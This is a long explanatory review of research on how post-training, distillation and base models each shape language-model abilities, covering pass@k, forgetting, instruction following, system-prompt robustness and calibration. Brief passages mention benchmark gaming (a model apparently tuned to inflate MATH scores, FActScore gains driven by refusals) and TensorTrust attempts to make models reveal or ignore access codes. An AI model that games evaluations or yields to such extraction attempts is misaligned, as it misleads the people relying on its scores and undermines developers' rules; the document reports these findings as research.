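*Scores in per cent, from Wu, Xuan and colleagues. The last two columns count questions relative to the base model at 256 attempts.*

Reinforcement learning gives the better model for someone who wants a single answer, but SFT is better for someone who can check many answers and keep a correct one, such as a programmer with a good set of tests. Across the six mathematics benchmarks, SFT never reduced the number of questions solved within 256 attempts, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four and raised it on two.

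However, only SFT used the dataset's worked solutions, which came from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. SFT's wider coverage may therefore be due more to DeepSeek-R1's solutions than to SFT itself.

### When reinforcement learning reaches new problems

These training runs may have been too short to add ability. NVIDIA trained its ProRL models with reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, and reported that this expanded what a 1.5B model could solve. Wu, Xuan and colleagues tested two of these models against their starting model on about 3,400 questions in mathematics, science, code, logic and general facts, mostly with thousands of attempts at each question. The later model solved 48 questions that the starting model never did, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved.

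Individual tasks went in different directions. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL got 96% right at one attempt and its starting model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task of counting animals' legs, ProRL led by 28% to 4% at one attempt and trailed by 30% to 40% at 1,024. On three other puzzle tasks, it was still ahead at the largest number of attempts. Long reinforcement learning can evidently add some ability, though in this case it lost more than it added. (With k in the thousands, some of the starting model's extra successes may be lucky guesses.)

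The result also depends on the subject tested. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models on six subjects, including mathematics, logic and tables. On AIME, the trained 7B model's pass@k curve met the base model's at k = 64, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but the trained 32B model stayed ahead of its base model at every k tested. On logic-grid puzzles, both trained models solved problems that their base models did not solve. These puzzles are probably much rarer in pretraining data than competition mathematics.

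The study also raised the models' large-k scores by making their sampling more random, so part of the loss in coverage is just a loss of variety in the answers. Yue and colleagues found that this helped a little, but their trained model still scored below its base.

Nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly what Qwen's pretraining data contains. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models on artificial word problems that take two to ten arithmetic operations. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems of various lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

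On problems of two to ten operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 points when the training problems were slightly longer than those in the model's earlier training (11 to 14 operations), but not when they were much longer.

Pretraining still limited what reinforcement learning could do. The team added a second kind of story to the problems, with different objects and relationships. Reinforcement learning could not extend the model's skills to these stories when they made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, but the skills transferred even to the hardest problems when simple examples of the stories made up 1%.

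These results suggest why the earlier studies disagree. Yue and colleagues tested mostly mathematics and code, which pretraining covers heavily, so reinforcement learning could add little. The models behind these results are tiny and the problems artificial, so we shouldn't expect the 1% threshold to hold for a real 8B model. But *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found the same general pattern. Reinforcement learning could combine separate skills into a new one if the model already had them, and otherwise only made existing solutions more frequent. *OMEGA* (2025) is less encouraging. Models trained on individual mathematical skills often scored above 69% on those skills, but had trouble combining them and remained near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

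A little outside help can also move the limit. GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, so the problems a model most needs to learn from are the ones that teach it least. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, try to fix this in rounds:

1. Sample 256 answers to each training problem and sort the problems by how many attempts the model needs.
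2. Take ten problems that the model barely solves and ten that it just fails to solve. Fine-tune the model on a teacher's solutions to these 20.
3. Run ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, then start again with the improved model.

After three rounds, five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models scored an average of 9.8 points higher on pass@256 than they did at the start. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points. Sixty worked solutions is very little data, so most of the training came from the model's own attempts. But the method uses a teacher, so its success doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone would have enabled the models to solve the same problems.

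Ordinary reinforcement learning runs on well-covered subjects therefore seem mostly to make a model succeed more often on problems it could already sometimes solve. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that reinforcement learning never adds ability. Nearly all of it comes from models of 32B parameters or smaller, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger runs would eventually overtake the base model.

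### Answers gained and lost

Post-training can also damage what a model learned earlier, and an average score hides this. If a model gains 18 correct answers per hundred questions and loses eight, its score rises by ten points, the same as if it had gained ten and lost none. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues counted both kinds of change on about 100 sets of questions for nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair being a model before and after training (*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, 2026).

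Many of the questions were multiple-choice, so some changes are only luck. If a model scores a before training and b after it, and each question has m options, the share of answers that should go from right to wrong through guessing alone is

(1 − a)/(m − 1) × (1 − b)

The first factor estimates the share of all questions that the model originally got right by guessing, and the second is the chance of getting a question wrong afterward. With four options and scores of 60% before post-training and 70% after, the product is 0.133 × 0.3, so we expect guessing to change 4% of answers from right to wrong. We expect it to change another 4% from wrong to right. So if we observe 8% lost and 18% gained, the corrected figures are 4% and 14%.

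Instruction tuning typically brought moderate gains in mathematics (Harmon and colleagues call changes of about 10% to 20% moderate), and reasoning training brought larger gains in mathematics and logic. Losses were mostly small, but larger on questions about culture and general knowledge. Bigger models tended to lose less. Reasoning training could therefore raise a model's average score while making it worse at recalling facts about a country's customs, for example.

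The count of lost answers doesn't show whether the model has forgotten anything. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct lost answers in every category, but when the researchers read its output, they found that it often ignored the prompt and sometimes wrote random text in several languages. They also warn that many gains probably come from easier access to existing knowledge. Random sampling adds to both counts. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem both before and after training, comparing one attempt from each will show a gain a quarter of the time and a loss a quarter of the time. The correction for guessing removes only part of this noise.

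Looking inside a model can help distinguish knowledge it has lost from knowledge it has but doesn't use. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or by an AI. Laubrock also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's internal activity. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not and were often reversed.

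Post-training made the answers slightly worse. Laubrock measured this with a standard statistic from psychology:

d′ = z(share of AI texts called AI) − z(share of human texts called AI)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A judge who calls 57% of AI texts and 43% of human texts "AI" has a d′ of about 0.35, and one who guesses has a d′ of zero. Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average, so it would have reduced that judge to guessing.

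Post-training helped on another task, in which models had to say whether statements were true, including statements containing "not". Probes could detect the truth almost perfectly from every model, but several base models answered poorly until post-training corrected them. In both tasks, post-training mainly changed how the model used information it already represented.

The authorship result is weaker evidence than the result on negated statements, because simple word counts also separated the texts. The probe may show only that the model represents which words it has read, not who wrote them. Laubrock also found that the direction of the effect depends on the training data. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data improved authorship judgments on newspapers and textbooks but reversed them on chat messages. Two models could therefore represent the same information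 equally well and still score very differently on a test of it, for reasons unrelated to size or pretraining.

### Distillation and the size of the teacher

Distillation is the hardest case to classify, because it counts as post-training but lets a small model benefit from the size of a larger teacher. It often works better than training the small model directly with reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares the two methods on Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and the other on answers from the 671B DeepSeek-R1.

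| Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

*Scores in per cent, from *DeepSeek-R1*. GPQA Diamond has hard science questions and LiveCodeBench has programming problems.*

The distilled models trained on about 800,000 examples, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). An example count is hard to compare with a number of reinforcement-learning steps, but the *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives GPU hours for both methods. At 8B, reinforcement learning reached 67.6 on AIME 2024 after 17,920 GPU hours, while distillation reached 74.4 after 1,800. Both runs started from a checkpoint already trained on larger models' written answers, so the reinforcement-learning model also benefited somewhat from a teacher.

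In this form of distillation, the student writes an answer and then learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token. The student gets guidance at every token, even in wrong answers, which is probably why the method needs so much less computing than reinforcement learning.

Those 1,800 hours don't include the compute used to train the teacher. By the 6ND estimate, pretraining Qwen 3's 32B teacher took about 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, roughly four times as much as pretraining the 8B student. The 235B teacher took less, about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs or three times as much as the student, because it uses only some of its parameters on each token. A company that already has such a teacher can reuse it with little extra compute, but a developer who had to train one first would need far more.

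Distillation also seems to add ability, while ordinary reinforcement learning mostly doesn't. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the distilled model scored much higher at every number of attempts. Alibaba reports that distillation improved its small models' pass@64 as well as their pass@1. When Wang and Heckel gave all their models the same practice, only the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 consistently kept its lead.

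Answer length may have widened the gap in Yue and colleagues' test. They allowed up to 16,384 tokens, but Qwen2.5-Math can handle only 4,096 at a time, while the distilled version can write much longer solutions. Length can't be the whole reason, since the distilled model also kept its lead in Wang and Heckel's tests, which allowed only 3,072 tokens.

A student model may learn facts as well as reasoning from its teacher. The Olmo 3 team attributes Qwen 3's lead in knowledge to distillation from larger models. Distillation may well explain some of this lead, but the base model seems more likely to be the main cause, since Qwen's base model was already well ahead of Olmo's before post-training. Distilling the same teachers into Olmo's base model would show how much of the lead remains.

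### What "explains" means in each case

If two models share a base, post-training explains the gap between them, whether it added ability or made existing ability easier to use. Both models inherited the same abilities from the base, so those abilities can't explain why they differ. The elicitation view may be right that a model's mathematical ability comes from its base, but post-training would still explain the gap between these two models.

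The distinction matters more when the base models differ. A post-training recipe that mainly brings out existing ability can add a lot to a base model that has the ability and little to one that doesn't. The chess study found an interaction of this kind, and the resulting difference in scores can't be attributed to the base model or the recipe alone.

Pass@k can help to tell what kind of gap it is. Take the problems that only the higher-scoring model solves, and sample both base models on them, say 256 times each:

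- If the lower-scoring model's base solves most of them, with sound reasoning, that model probably lacks good post-training rather than ability. A better recipe might close the gap.
- If only the higher-scoring model's base solves them, the difference existed before post-training, even if ordinary scores showed it only afterward.
- If neither base solves them, the higher-scoring model's post-training probably added something. The next thing to check is whether it had a teacher.

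A base model may fail a test only because it doesn't answer in the expected format, so its prompt should include a few worked examples. Allowing many attempts doesn't reveal ability on a multiple-choice test, because 256 attempts will almost always include the right letter even if the model is guessing.

If the post-training used a teacher model, it can explain the gap between two models of the same size, but the teacher's size may also contribute. Naming the cause in full, for example "distillation from a 235B model", makes this clearer. A developer can measure the effect of the teacher's size by repeating the recipe with teachers of different sizes, including one no larger than the student. If the small teacher works just as well, the gain comes from the method. If it works less well, the gap is partly an effect of size, even though the two models being compared are equally big.

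## Repeat the comparison for instruction following and robustness

Most of the comparisons so far tested mathematics, where the base model often mattered a great deal. Post-training might matter more for instruction following and robustness, because ordinary pretraining text contains a lot of mathematics but few examples of an assistant following a developer's rules when a user wants something else. Robustness here means behaving as intended when the input is misleading, hostile or full of irrelevant detail.

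### IFEval and IFBench by stage

The released stages of Olmo 3 32B Think show how far instruction following can move on one base model.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Think: SFT | 83.9 | 37.0 | 69.1 |
| + DPO | 80.6 | 34.4 | 78.6 |
| + reinforcement learning, 750 steps | 89.0 | 47.6 | 74.2 |
| + reinforcement learning, 2,300 steps | 93.8 | 68.1 | 69.1 |
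| Qwen 3 32B | 86.5 | 37.3 | 75.6 |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B Think | 85.5 | 55.1 | 80.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 78.7 | 23.8 | 26.2 |

*Scores from Ettinger and colleagues.*

Olmo's training included the types of instruction that IFEval uses, so its high score there may reflect little more than that training. IFBench uses other types, and a model that has learned to keep to a word limit, for example, might still fail when asked to order its sentences in an unusual way. Olmo's training also drew on a set made for IFBench, but IFBench is still the better test of unfamiliar instructions.

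In the training stages after SFT, Olmo gained 31 points on IFBench, compared with 12 on AIME 2025. The entire IFBench gain came from reinforcement learning, and extending the run from 750 to 2,300 steps added 20.5 points. The scores were still improving when the developers ran out of compute.

DPO lowered both instruction-following scores while raising AlpacaEval by 9.5 points, and the same happened at 7B. The 3.3-point drop on IFEval is probably real, since the typical standard deviation between runs is 0.9. In the preference pairs, the preferred answer came from a larger model and the rejected one from a much smaller model, so obeying a constraint was not specifically rewarded. The longer reinforcement learning had the opposite effect and brought AlpacaEval back to its level after SFT. A recipe can evidently make a judge like a model's answers more while making them follow the prompt less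 exactly, or the reverse.

After SFT, Olmo was level with Qwen 3 32B on IFBench. It finished 31 points ahead with its base model and size unchanged, so later post-training produced the whole lead. We can't conclude from this that Qwen's base model is worse for instruction following, because it didn't get the same reinforcement learning in this comparison.

SFT data can have an equally large effect. Ettinger and colleagues trained an OLMo 2 checkpoint on 100,000 long reasoning examples from the OpenThoughts3 collection, and it scored 35.7 on IFEval. Adding up to 100,000 examples with precise instructions raised that score to 70.4 and left MATH almost unchanged (74.6 before, 74.5 after), although a coding score fell from 35.4 to 25.0. Replacing only the code examples in the original mix with code from another source lowered IFEval from 35.7 to 26.6. Reasoning data alone doesn't seem to teach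 a model to follow precise instructions, which helps explain the poor IFEval score of OpenThinker3, a model trained on OpenThoughts3.

A model may not need to be outstanding at mathematics to follow instructions well. Xu and colleagues report that Apertus 1.5 8B follows instructions better than every model they compared it with, including models whose developers release only the weights. Its training continued from the original Apertus 8B, whose base model was far weaker at mathematics than Qwen 3 8B's. But this is the developers' own comparison of finished models, and they had also trained the base on another 4 trillion tokens, so it doesn't show how much of the lead came from post-training.

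### The same fine-tuning on several base models

A system prompt contains instructions that a developer places before the conversation, and it should take precedence over the user's requests. For example, if the system prompt limits an assistant to writing sales emails, the assistant should decline to write a complaint about a streaming subscription. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave different base models the same fine-tuning, then tested how well they followed system prompts. This design is needed to separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the base model.

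The ordinary recipe was SFT on general chat data with simple system prompts. The targeted recipe used SFT on a more varied set of about 150,000 examples, many with realistic system prompts, followed by DPO on about 30,000 pairs. In a third of these pairs, the better answer came from GPT-4o and the worse one from Mistral 7B, which failed to follow the system prompt more often.

The tests included:

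- Handwritten: 239 requests that either fit the system prompt or conflict with it.
- Distractors: 504 conversations padded with unrelated tasks, such as translation.
- TensorTrust: attempts by players of an online game to make a model reveal or ignore an access code, plus legitimate uses of the code.
- System-IFEval: IFEval with the constraints moved into the system prompt.

| Base model and recipe | Handwritten | Distractors | TensorTrust | System-IFEval |
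|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary | 38.9 (33–45) | 21.2 (18–25) | 65.7 (62–69) | 52.1 (48–57) |
| Llama 3 8B, targeted | 64.9 (59–71) | 66.7 (63–71) | 77.1 (73–81) | 77.9 (74–82) |
| OLMo 2 7B, ordinary | 25.1 (20–31) | 20.2 (17–24) | 52.8 (49–57) | 35.1 (31–39) |
| OLMo 2 7B, targeted | 45.6 (39–52) | 49.0 (45–53) | 68.8 (65–73) | 64.9 (61–69) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary | 26.4 (21–32) | 21.6 (18–25) | 49.2 (45–53) | 50.9 (46–55) |
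| Qwen 2.5 7B, targeted | 56.9 (51–63) | 74.0 (70–78) | 54.9 (51–59) | 68.7 (65–73) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary | 22.2 (17–28) | 17.5 (14–21) | 58.7 (55–63) | 39.1 (35–44) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, targeted | 56.5 (50–63) | 52.2 (48–57) | 74.8 (71–79) | 69.1 (65–73) |

*Scores in per cent from Mu and colleagues, with 95% intervals rounded to whole points.*

The recipe mattered more than the base on the distractors, but the reverse was true on TensorTrust. Applying the earlier two-by-two method to Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B gives:

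| Average share | Distractors | TensorTrust |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted recipe | +49.0 | +8.6 |
| Llama base instead of Qwen | −3.9 | +19.4 |
| Interaction (extra gain on Llama) | −6.9 | +5.7 |

*Points, calculated from the scores above.*

Even within robustness to misleading input, the answer depends on the kind of input. The distractor scores also repeat a pattern from the reasoning experiments. The three 7B and 8B models scored within 1.4 points of each other with ordinary SFT, but up to 25 points apart with the targeted recipe. A comparison using only ordinary SFT would not have shown how differently these base models respond to training.

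This study also provides something that the InstructGPT comparison lacked, a larger model that had already had post-training. Llama 3.2 3B with the targeted recipe beat Llama 3 8B with ordinary SFT on all four tests. A better recipe can therefore outweigh more than a doubling of size on this skill, at least when the larger model's recipe is weak. (The two Llamas come from different releases, so their pretraining differs too.)

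Meta's own recipe is a stronger baseline for the targeted recipe. Llama 3 8B Instruct, built from the same base model, scored 41.8 on the handwritten test, 53.6 on distractors, 49.7 on TensorTrust and 64.7 on System-IFEval. The targeted version scored between 13 and 27 points higher. By comparison, the overall averages of Tülu 3 and Meta's recipe on Llama 3.1 8B differed by about two points. Two recipes with similar averages across a broad set of benchmarks could still produce models that differ widely on a skill that only one developer worked on.

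After Mu and colleagues applied their recipe to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it outscored even the 671B DeepSeek-R1 on every test they ran. They suspect that DeepSeek didn't prioritize following system prompts. They held out the 14 system prompts used in the handwritten test, but their training prompts came from the same sources, so greater familiarity with the test probably explains part of the win.

The same stage can also help one base model and hurt another. Adding DPO after the better SFT raised Llama 3 8B's TensorTrust score from 73.1 to 77.1 but lowered Qwen's from 63.9 to 54.9. Another test, which measures rule-following in games and security tasks, suggests one reason. DPO raised OLMo 2's score on rules that require an action from 60.4 to 81.2 but lowered its score on rules that forbid one from 92.9 to 59.6. The model had become more likely to act, which developers want only in some cases.

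Each combination was trained only once, so the intervals in the table cover the choice of test cases but not how much the results would vary if training were repeated. Random variation between pretraining runs may also matter. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that models given identical data and safety training still differed in where their safety behavior failed, depending on the pretraining run.

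### When someone alters the evidence

Another way to test robustness is to alter the material a model reads and check whether its judgment changes when it should. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) did this with Olmo 3, measuring how well the model distinguished sound sources from faulty ones. A score of zero means the model treated them alike.

| Olmo 3 stage | Incoherent methods | Fabricated statistics |
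|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| DPO | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Longer reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.06 |

*Scores from *Trust, but Don't Verify*.*

Reinforcement learning made the model better at noticing incoherent descriptions of methods, but it barely helped with made-up numbers. That makes sense, because careful reasoning can expose an incoherent method, while an invented number may look plausible. The model was already weak at noticing made-up numbers after SFT, so later training didn't cause the problem, but we can't tell from these scores whether it came from SFT or the base model.

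Sometimes the altered detail should make no difference at all. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, asked models whether claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact were true, and attached an invented profile of the person who posted each claim. They compared posters in service or manual jobs with accountants, executives and physicians. From the probabilities of the next word, they calculated

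p = P(False) / [ P(True) + P(False) ]

job gap = z(p for a lower-status job) − z(p for a higher-status job)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, as before. A positive gap means that the model doubts people in lower-status jobs more.

The comparison fills three cells of a two-by-two table:

| Change in job gap from base to final model | Tülu 3 recipe or one based on it | Meta's recipe |
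|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.021 | −0.002 |
| OLMo 2 32B | +0.023 | – |

*Changes from AlDahoul and Zaki.*

The models in the top row share a base model, and of these only Tülu 3 came to doubt posters based on their jobs. OLMo 2, which has a different base but shares post-training data with Tülu 3, did too. The researchers conclude that the effect depends on the post-training recipe, and the table supports that better than any single pair of models could.

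The effect is tiny. Near an even chance, 0.021 corresponds to less than one percentage point. Training also shifts how models react to details such as a poster's star sign or favorite color, so AlDahoul and Zaki counted a change only if it exceeded this drift:

Δ − 1.96 √( SE² + σ²drift ) > 0

Δ is the change in the job gap, SE is its standard error, and σdrift is the typical change for irrelevant details. Both models passed, but when the profile named the job on a separate line instead of in a short biography, the change was 0.032 for Tülu 3 and 0.001 for OLMo 2. In earlier tests of smaller OLMo 2 models, the 7B showed no reliable change, and the 13B failed a check on whether it used the profile at all. Among the models tested, the recipe seems to be necessary for the effect, but it may not produce it on every base model.

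Simple classifiers could identify the poster's job almost perfectly from OLMo 2 32B's internal activations at every training stage. The base model was slightly more inclined to believe posters in lower-status jobs, and SFT reversed that. As in Laubrock's experiments on negated statements, post-training changed how the model used information it already had. The post-training recipe as a whole is a good explanation, but a search of the 866,138 SFT conversations didn't find a source for the reversal, and nobody yet knows which part of the recipe is responsible.

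### When models reply to each other

Zhang and colleagues compared the effects of size, recipe and model family in conversations between two models. One model replied to a forum post, and the other replied to both the post and the first reply. The researchers then checked the second reply for 18 hedging phrases, such as "perhaps" and "it seems". Their most controlled comparison used four versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

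| First reply written by | Meta's Instruct replies | Tülu 3 after DPO replies | Tülu 3 after RLVR replies | R1-distilled model replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Instruct | 40 | 28 | 29 | 20 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 34 | 21 | 21 | 16 |
| Tülu 3 after RLVR | 35 | 24 | 23 | 16 |
| R1-distilled model | 40 | 20 | 22 | 34 |

*Percentage of second replies that hedge, from Zhang and colleagues. DeepSeek made the R1-distilled model by distilling DeepSeek-R1 into Llama.*

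The distilled model hedged about twice as often when answering a copy of itself as when answering Tülu 3, a difference of 18 points. That is larger than any comparable effect the researchers found when they changed the partner's family instead. Changing size had a smaller effect, moving the hedging rate in first replies by at most 8.2 points.

But the evidence that recipe matters more than family depends mostly on that one distilled model. The other three versions changed by no more than about eight points across partners. Conversational style varied more among three Llama recipes, including the distilled one, than among three models from different families. Replacing the distilled model with another version of Tülu 3 made the Llama group vary much less than the group from different families.

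The gap between recipes also depends on which text is counted. In first replies, recipes differed by up to 76.5 points when the count included all the text, but by only 19.5 when it included only the final paragraph. Much of the larger gap comes from reasoning that the distilled model writes out in its reply. Agreement between the phrase list and a language-model judge was also only fair on the Llama replies, with a kappa of 0.38 (zero is chance agreement and one is perfect). The results show that distillation can change how a model talks to others more than a change of family does, but not that recipes usually have this effect.

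### Loss of variety

Post-training can make a model worse at tasks that need its answers to vary. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to choose among options with stated probabilities, then compared 200 answers with the target. Their error measure is the total-variation distance:

error = ½ Σ | share of answers for option i − target share for option i |

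If the target is 70% A and 30% B but the model always says A, the error is ½ (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. In OLMo 2, the average error over five targets grew at every stage:

| OLMo 2 stage | Average error |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| SFT | 0.321 |
| DPO | 0.411 |
| RLVR | 0.442 |

*Errors from Jang and colleagues.*

More training as such doesn't seem to be the cause. Qwen2.5-Coder had trillions of extra pretraining tokens on top of the Qwen 2.5 base and an error of 0.168, slightly better than the base's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned model's error was 0.540. The researchers also scaled the SFT update to OLMo 2 up and down:

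weights = base weights + α × (SFT weights − base weights)

The error rose from 0.236 at α = 0 to 0.317 at α = 1 and 0.410 at α = 1.25, so moving the model further in the SFT direction made it worse.

The base models of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B were almost equally good at this task, with errors of 0.19 to 0.20. Their instruction-tuned versions had errors of 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54. Post-training evidently created a gap between these similarly sized models, but without swapping the recipes between them, we can't tell how much the base models contributed to the different results after post-training.

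Most users won't mind less varied answers, since they usually want the same good answer each time. But researchers who use models to simulate survey respondents need realistic variety. In one test, GPT-4o answered survey questions as invented people, with 50 attempts for each combination of person and question. In 57% of combinations, it gave the same answer every time. The model could describe the distribution of opinions much more accurately than its simulated answers reproduced it, so the problem was mostly in sampling rather than knowledge.

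### Confidence and factual reliability

A model's confidence helps catch errors only if it tends to be lower when the model is wrong. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this on about 22,000 short factual questions. It defined confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and counted answers at 0.95 or above as highly confident.

| Model | Highly confident answers: base | Share wrong | Highly confident answers: instruction-tuned | Share wrong |
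|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2,475 | 3.9% | 5,499 | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,444 | 2.6% | 5,592 | 10.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1,935 | 2.6% | 6,908 | 25.6% |

*Calculated from Huang and colleagues.*

The paper's headline result is that post-training multiplied the number of highly confident errors by 10 to 35 across five pairs of models. The share of highly confident answers that were wrong is a fairer measure, because the tuned models also gave many more confident answers that were right. That share rose about three to ten times, which is still a serious loss of reliability. By this measure, the Llama and Qwen base models were equally reliable, but Qwen was much less reliable than Llama after instruction tuning.

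Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase in highly confident errors to changes in the weights, but their own test of the prompt format suggests a mixed cause. The base Llama model made 18 such errors, while the tuned model made 637 with the chat format and 108 without it. Removing the format therefore left only about a seventh of the increase for Llama, compared with about a third for Qwen and half for Mistral. The weights clearly contribute, but the chat format accounts for most of the effect in Llama. People normally use these models with the chat format, so they encounter these errors whatever the cause.

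Later stages can nevertheless improve the accuracy of longer answers. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) prompted checkpoints from the stages of Olmo 3 7B Instruct to write biographies of 500 people, and checked each claim against Wikipedia. They also prompted them about 500 varied entities, such as companies and places, and checked those answers against web searches.

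| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: FActScore | Varied entities: supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | 30.7% | 34.7 | 77.9% |
| + DPO | 200 | 45.7% | 66.3 | 76.6% |
| + RLVR | 229 | 51.8% | 72.4 | 78.5% |

*Results from Becker and colleagues. The percentages cover only answers that weren't refusals.*

FActScore averages the share of supported claims per answer but gives a refusal full marks. The final model refused 45.8% of the biography requests, so

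72.4 = 45.8 + 54.2% × (average score of the answers it gave)

which puts the average for actual answers at about 49. The same calculation gives 34 after SFT. So the model's answers did become more accurate, by about 15 points, but the 38-point rise in FActScore owes more to refusals. Even the 15 points may partly reflect the model avoiding the people it knew least about. For someone who needs reliable biographies, declining to answer is often the right behavior, but it isn't the same as knowing more. On the varied entities, where the model refused far less, the share of supported claims hardly changed.

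Becker and colleagues suspected that SFT teaches models to guess when the example answers contain facts the base model doesn't know. They tested this by asking the Olmo base model several questions about each claim in 3,468 examples and removing the claims it couldn't recall consistently. On the varied entities, the share of claims that were supported was 82.7% after SFT on the rewritten examples, compared with 77.9% after SFT on the originals. It was also higher than with Olmo's full three-stage recipe. But the model trained on the rewritten examples refused 40 times instead of six and made fewer supported claims in total.

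A more controlled experiment on Qwen 3 4B fixed the number of answers and refusals in the training data and varied only the share of facts the base model had already learned. When it had learned all of them, 51.8% of the claims in biographies were supported, compared with 39.1% when it had learned none. The best SFT data for factual reliability therefore depends on which facts the base model has already learned, and the same examples could make one 7B model guess more than another.

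## Use surveys of many models to see where size still counts

Surveys of released models cover a much wider range of sizes, developers and recipes than an experiment that swaps recipes between two 8B base models, which leaves open whether a good 3B model could have done as well or how much better a 70B one would have done. Surveys can show the highest score anyone has reached with a model of a given size, and whether that score is rising.

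Surveys of many models are much worse at showing why size still counts than where, because developers don't assign recipes to models at random. Suppose a company gives its 70B model a recipe that adds ten points more than the one it uses at 7B. In a survey that records size but not the quality of the recipe, all ten points will look like an effect of size. Distillation causes the opposite error, since small models with large teachers make size look less important than it is. Newer models also tend to have had more pretraining, more mid-training and more practice on test-like tasks, so release date is a proxy for several causes at once.

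### Estimating the best attainable score

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for about 5,000 models and tested more than 2,000 others themselves. The models date from 2022 to March 2026, and most are post-trained versions of a small number of open base models. For each model, they estimated the compute used to pretrain its base. They then estimated how high a post-trained model can score at each level of compute.

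The single best score at each level is unreliable because it tends to rise just because more people have tried, and one odd model can set it. For example, one fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 48% on the hardest MATH problems, while the next best model with the same base scored 8%. The outlier has "Benchmaxx" in its name, which suggests it was tuned to do well on benchmarks, though Zhang and colleagues didn't try to confirm why it scored so high.

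They estimated the 98th percentile instead, which is the score that only 2% of models at that level of compute exceed. Ordinary curve fitting penalises misses equally in both directions, so the curve passes through the middle of the points. Quantile regression makes the penalties unequal. If r is a model's score minus the height of the curve, the penalty is

0.98 × r for a model above the curve

0.02 × |r| for a model below it

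A model ten points above the curve therefore adds 49 times as much penalty as one ten points below. Raising the curve slightly reduces the total penalty by 0.98 per point for every model above it and adds 0.02 per point for every model below. The two effects balance when about 2% of the models are above the curve.

The curve itself is S-shaped:

limit = floor + rise × σ(a + b log₁₀ C)

C is the pretraining compute and σ is the same logistic function as in the DPO loss. The floor is the limit at very low compute, the rise is the most that extra compute can add, and a and b set where the climb happens and how steep it is. For an invented test with a floor of 10%, a rise of 80 points, a b of 2 and a midpoint at 10²³ FLOPs, the limit is 50% at 10²³, 80% at 10²⁴ and 89% at 10²⁵. The first tenfold increase in compute adds 30 points and the next adds only eight. If scale seems to have stopped mattering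 in a survey, the reason may therefore only be that the test has become too easy.

| Test | Estimated limit at 10²⁴ FLOPs | Gain from post-training | Does the curve hold for newer models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.8 | Large | Mostly |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 70.0 | Small | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.3 | Small | Yes |
| MATH, hardest level | 53.9 | Large | No |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 53.5 | Small | Yes |
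| GPQA | 42.4 | Small | Yes |

*Limits in per cent, from Zhang and colleagues. By the 6ND estimate, 10²⁴ FLOPs is about four times the pretraining compute of Olmo 3 7B and a little over half that of Qwen 3 8B.*

For the last column, the researchers fitted the curve to models from one period of a few months and checked it against models from the next. On four tests, the share of newer models at or below the curve stayed within two points of the intended 98%. This check is fairly loose, because an error of two points can mean that 4% of the newer models beat the curve, twice the intended share. Even a flat line that ignored compute was off by only 3.6 points on average across the six tests, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve.

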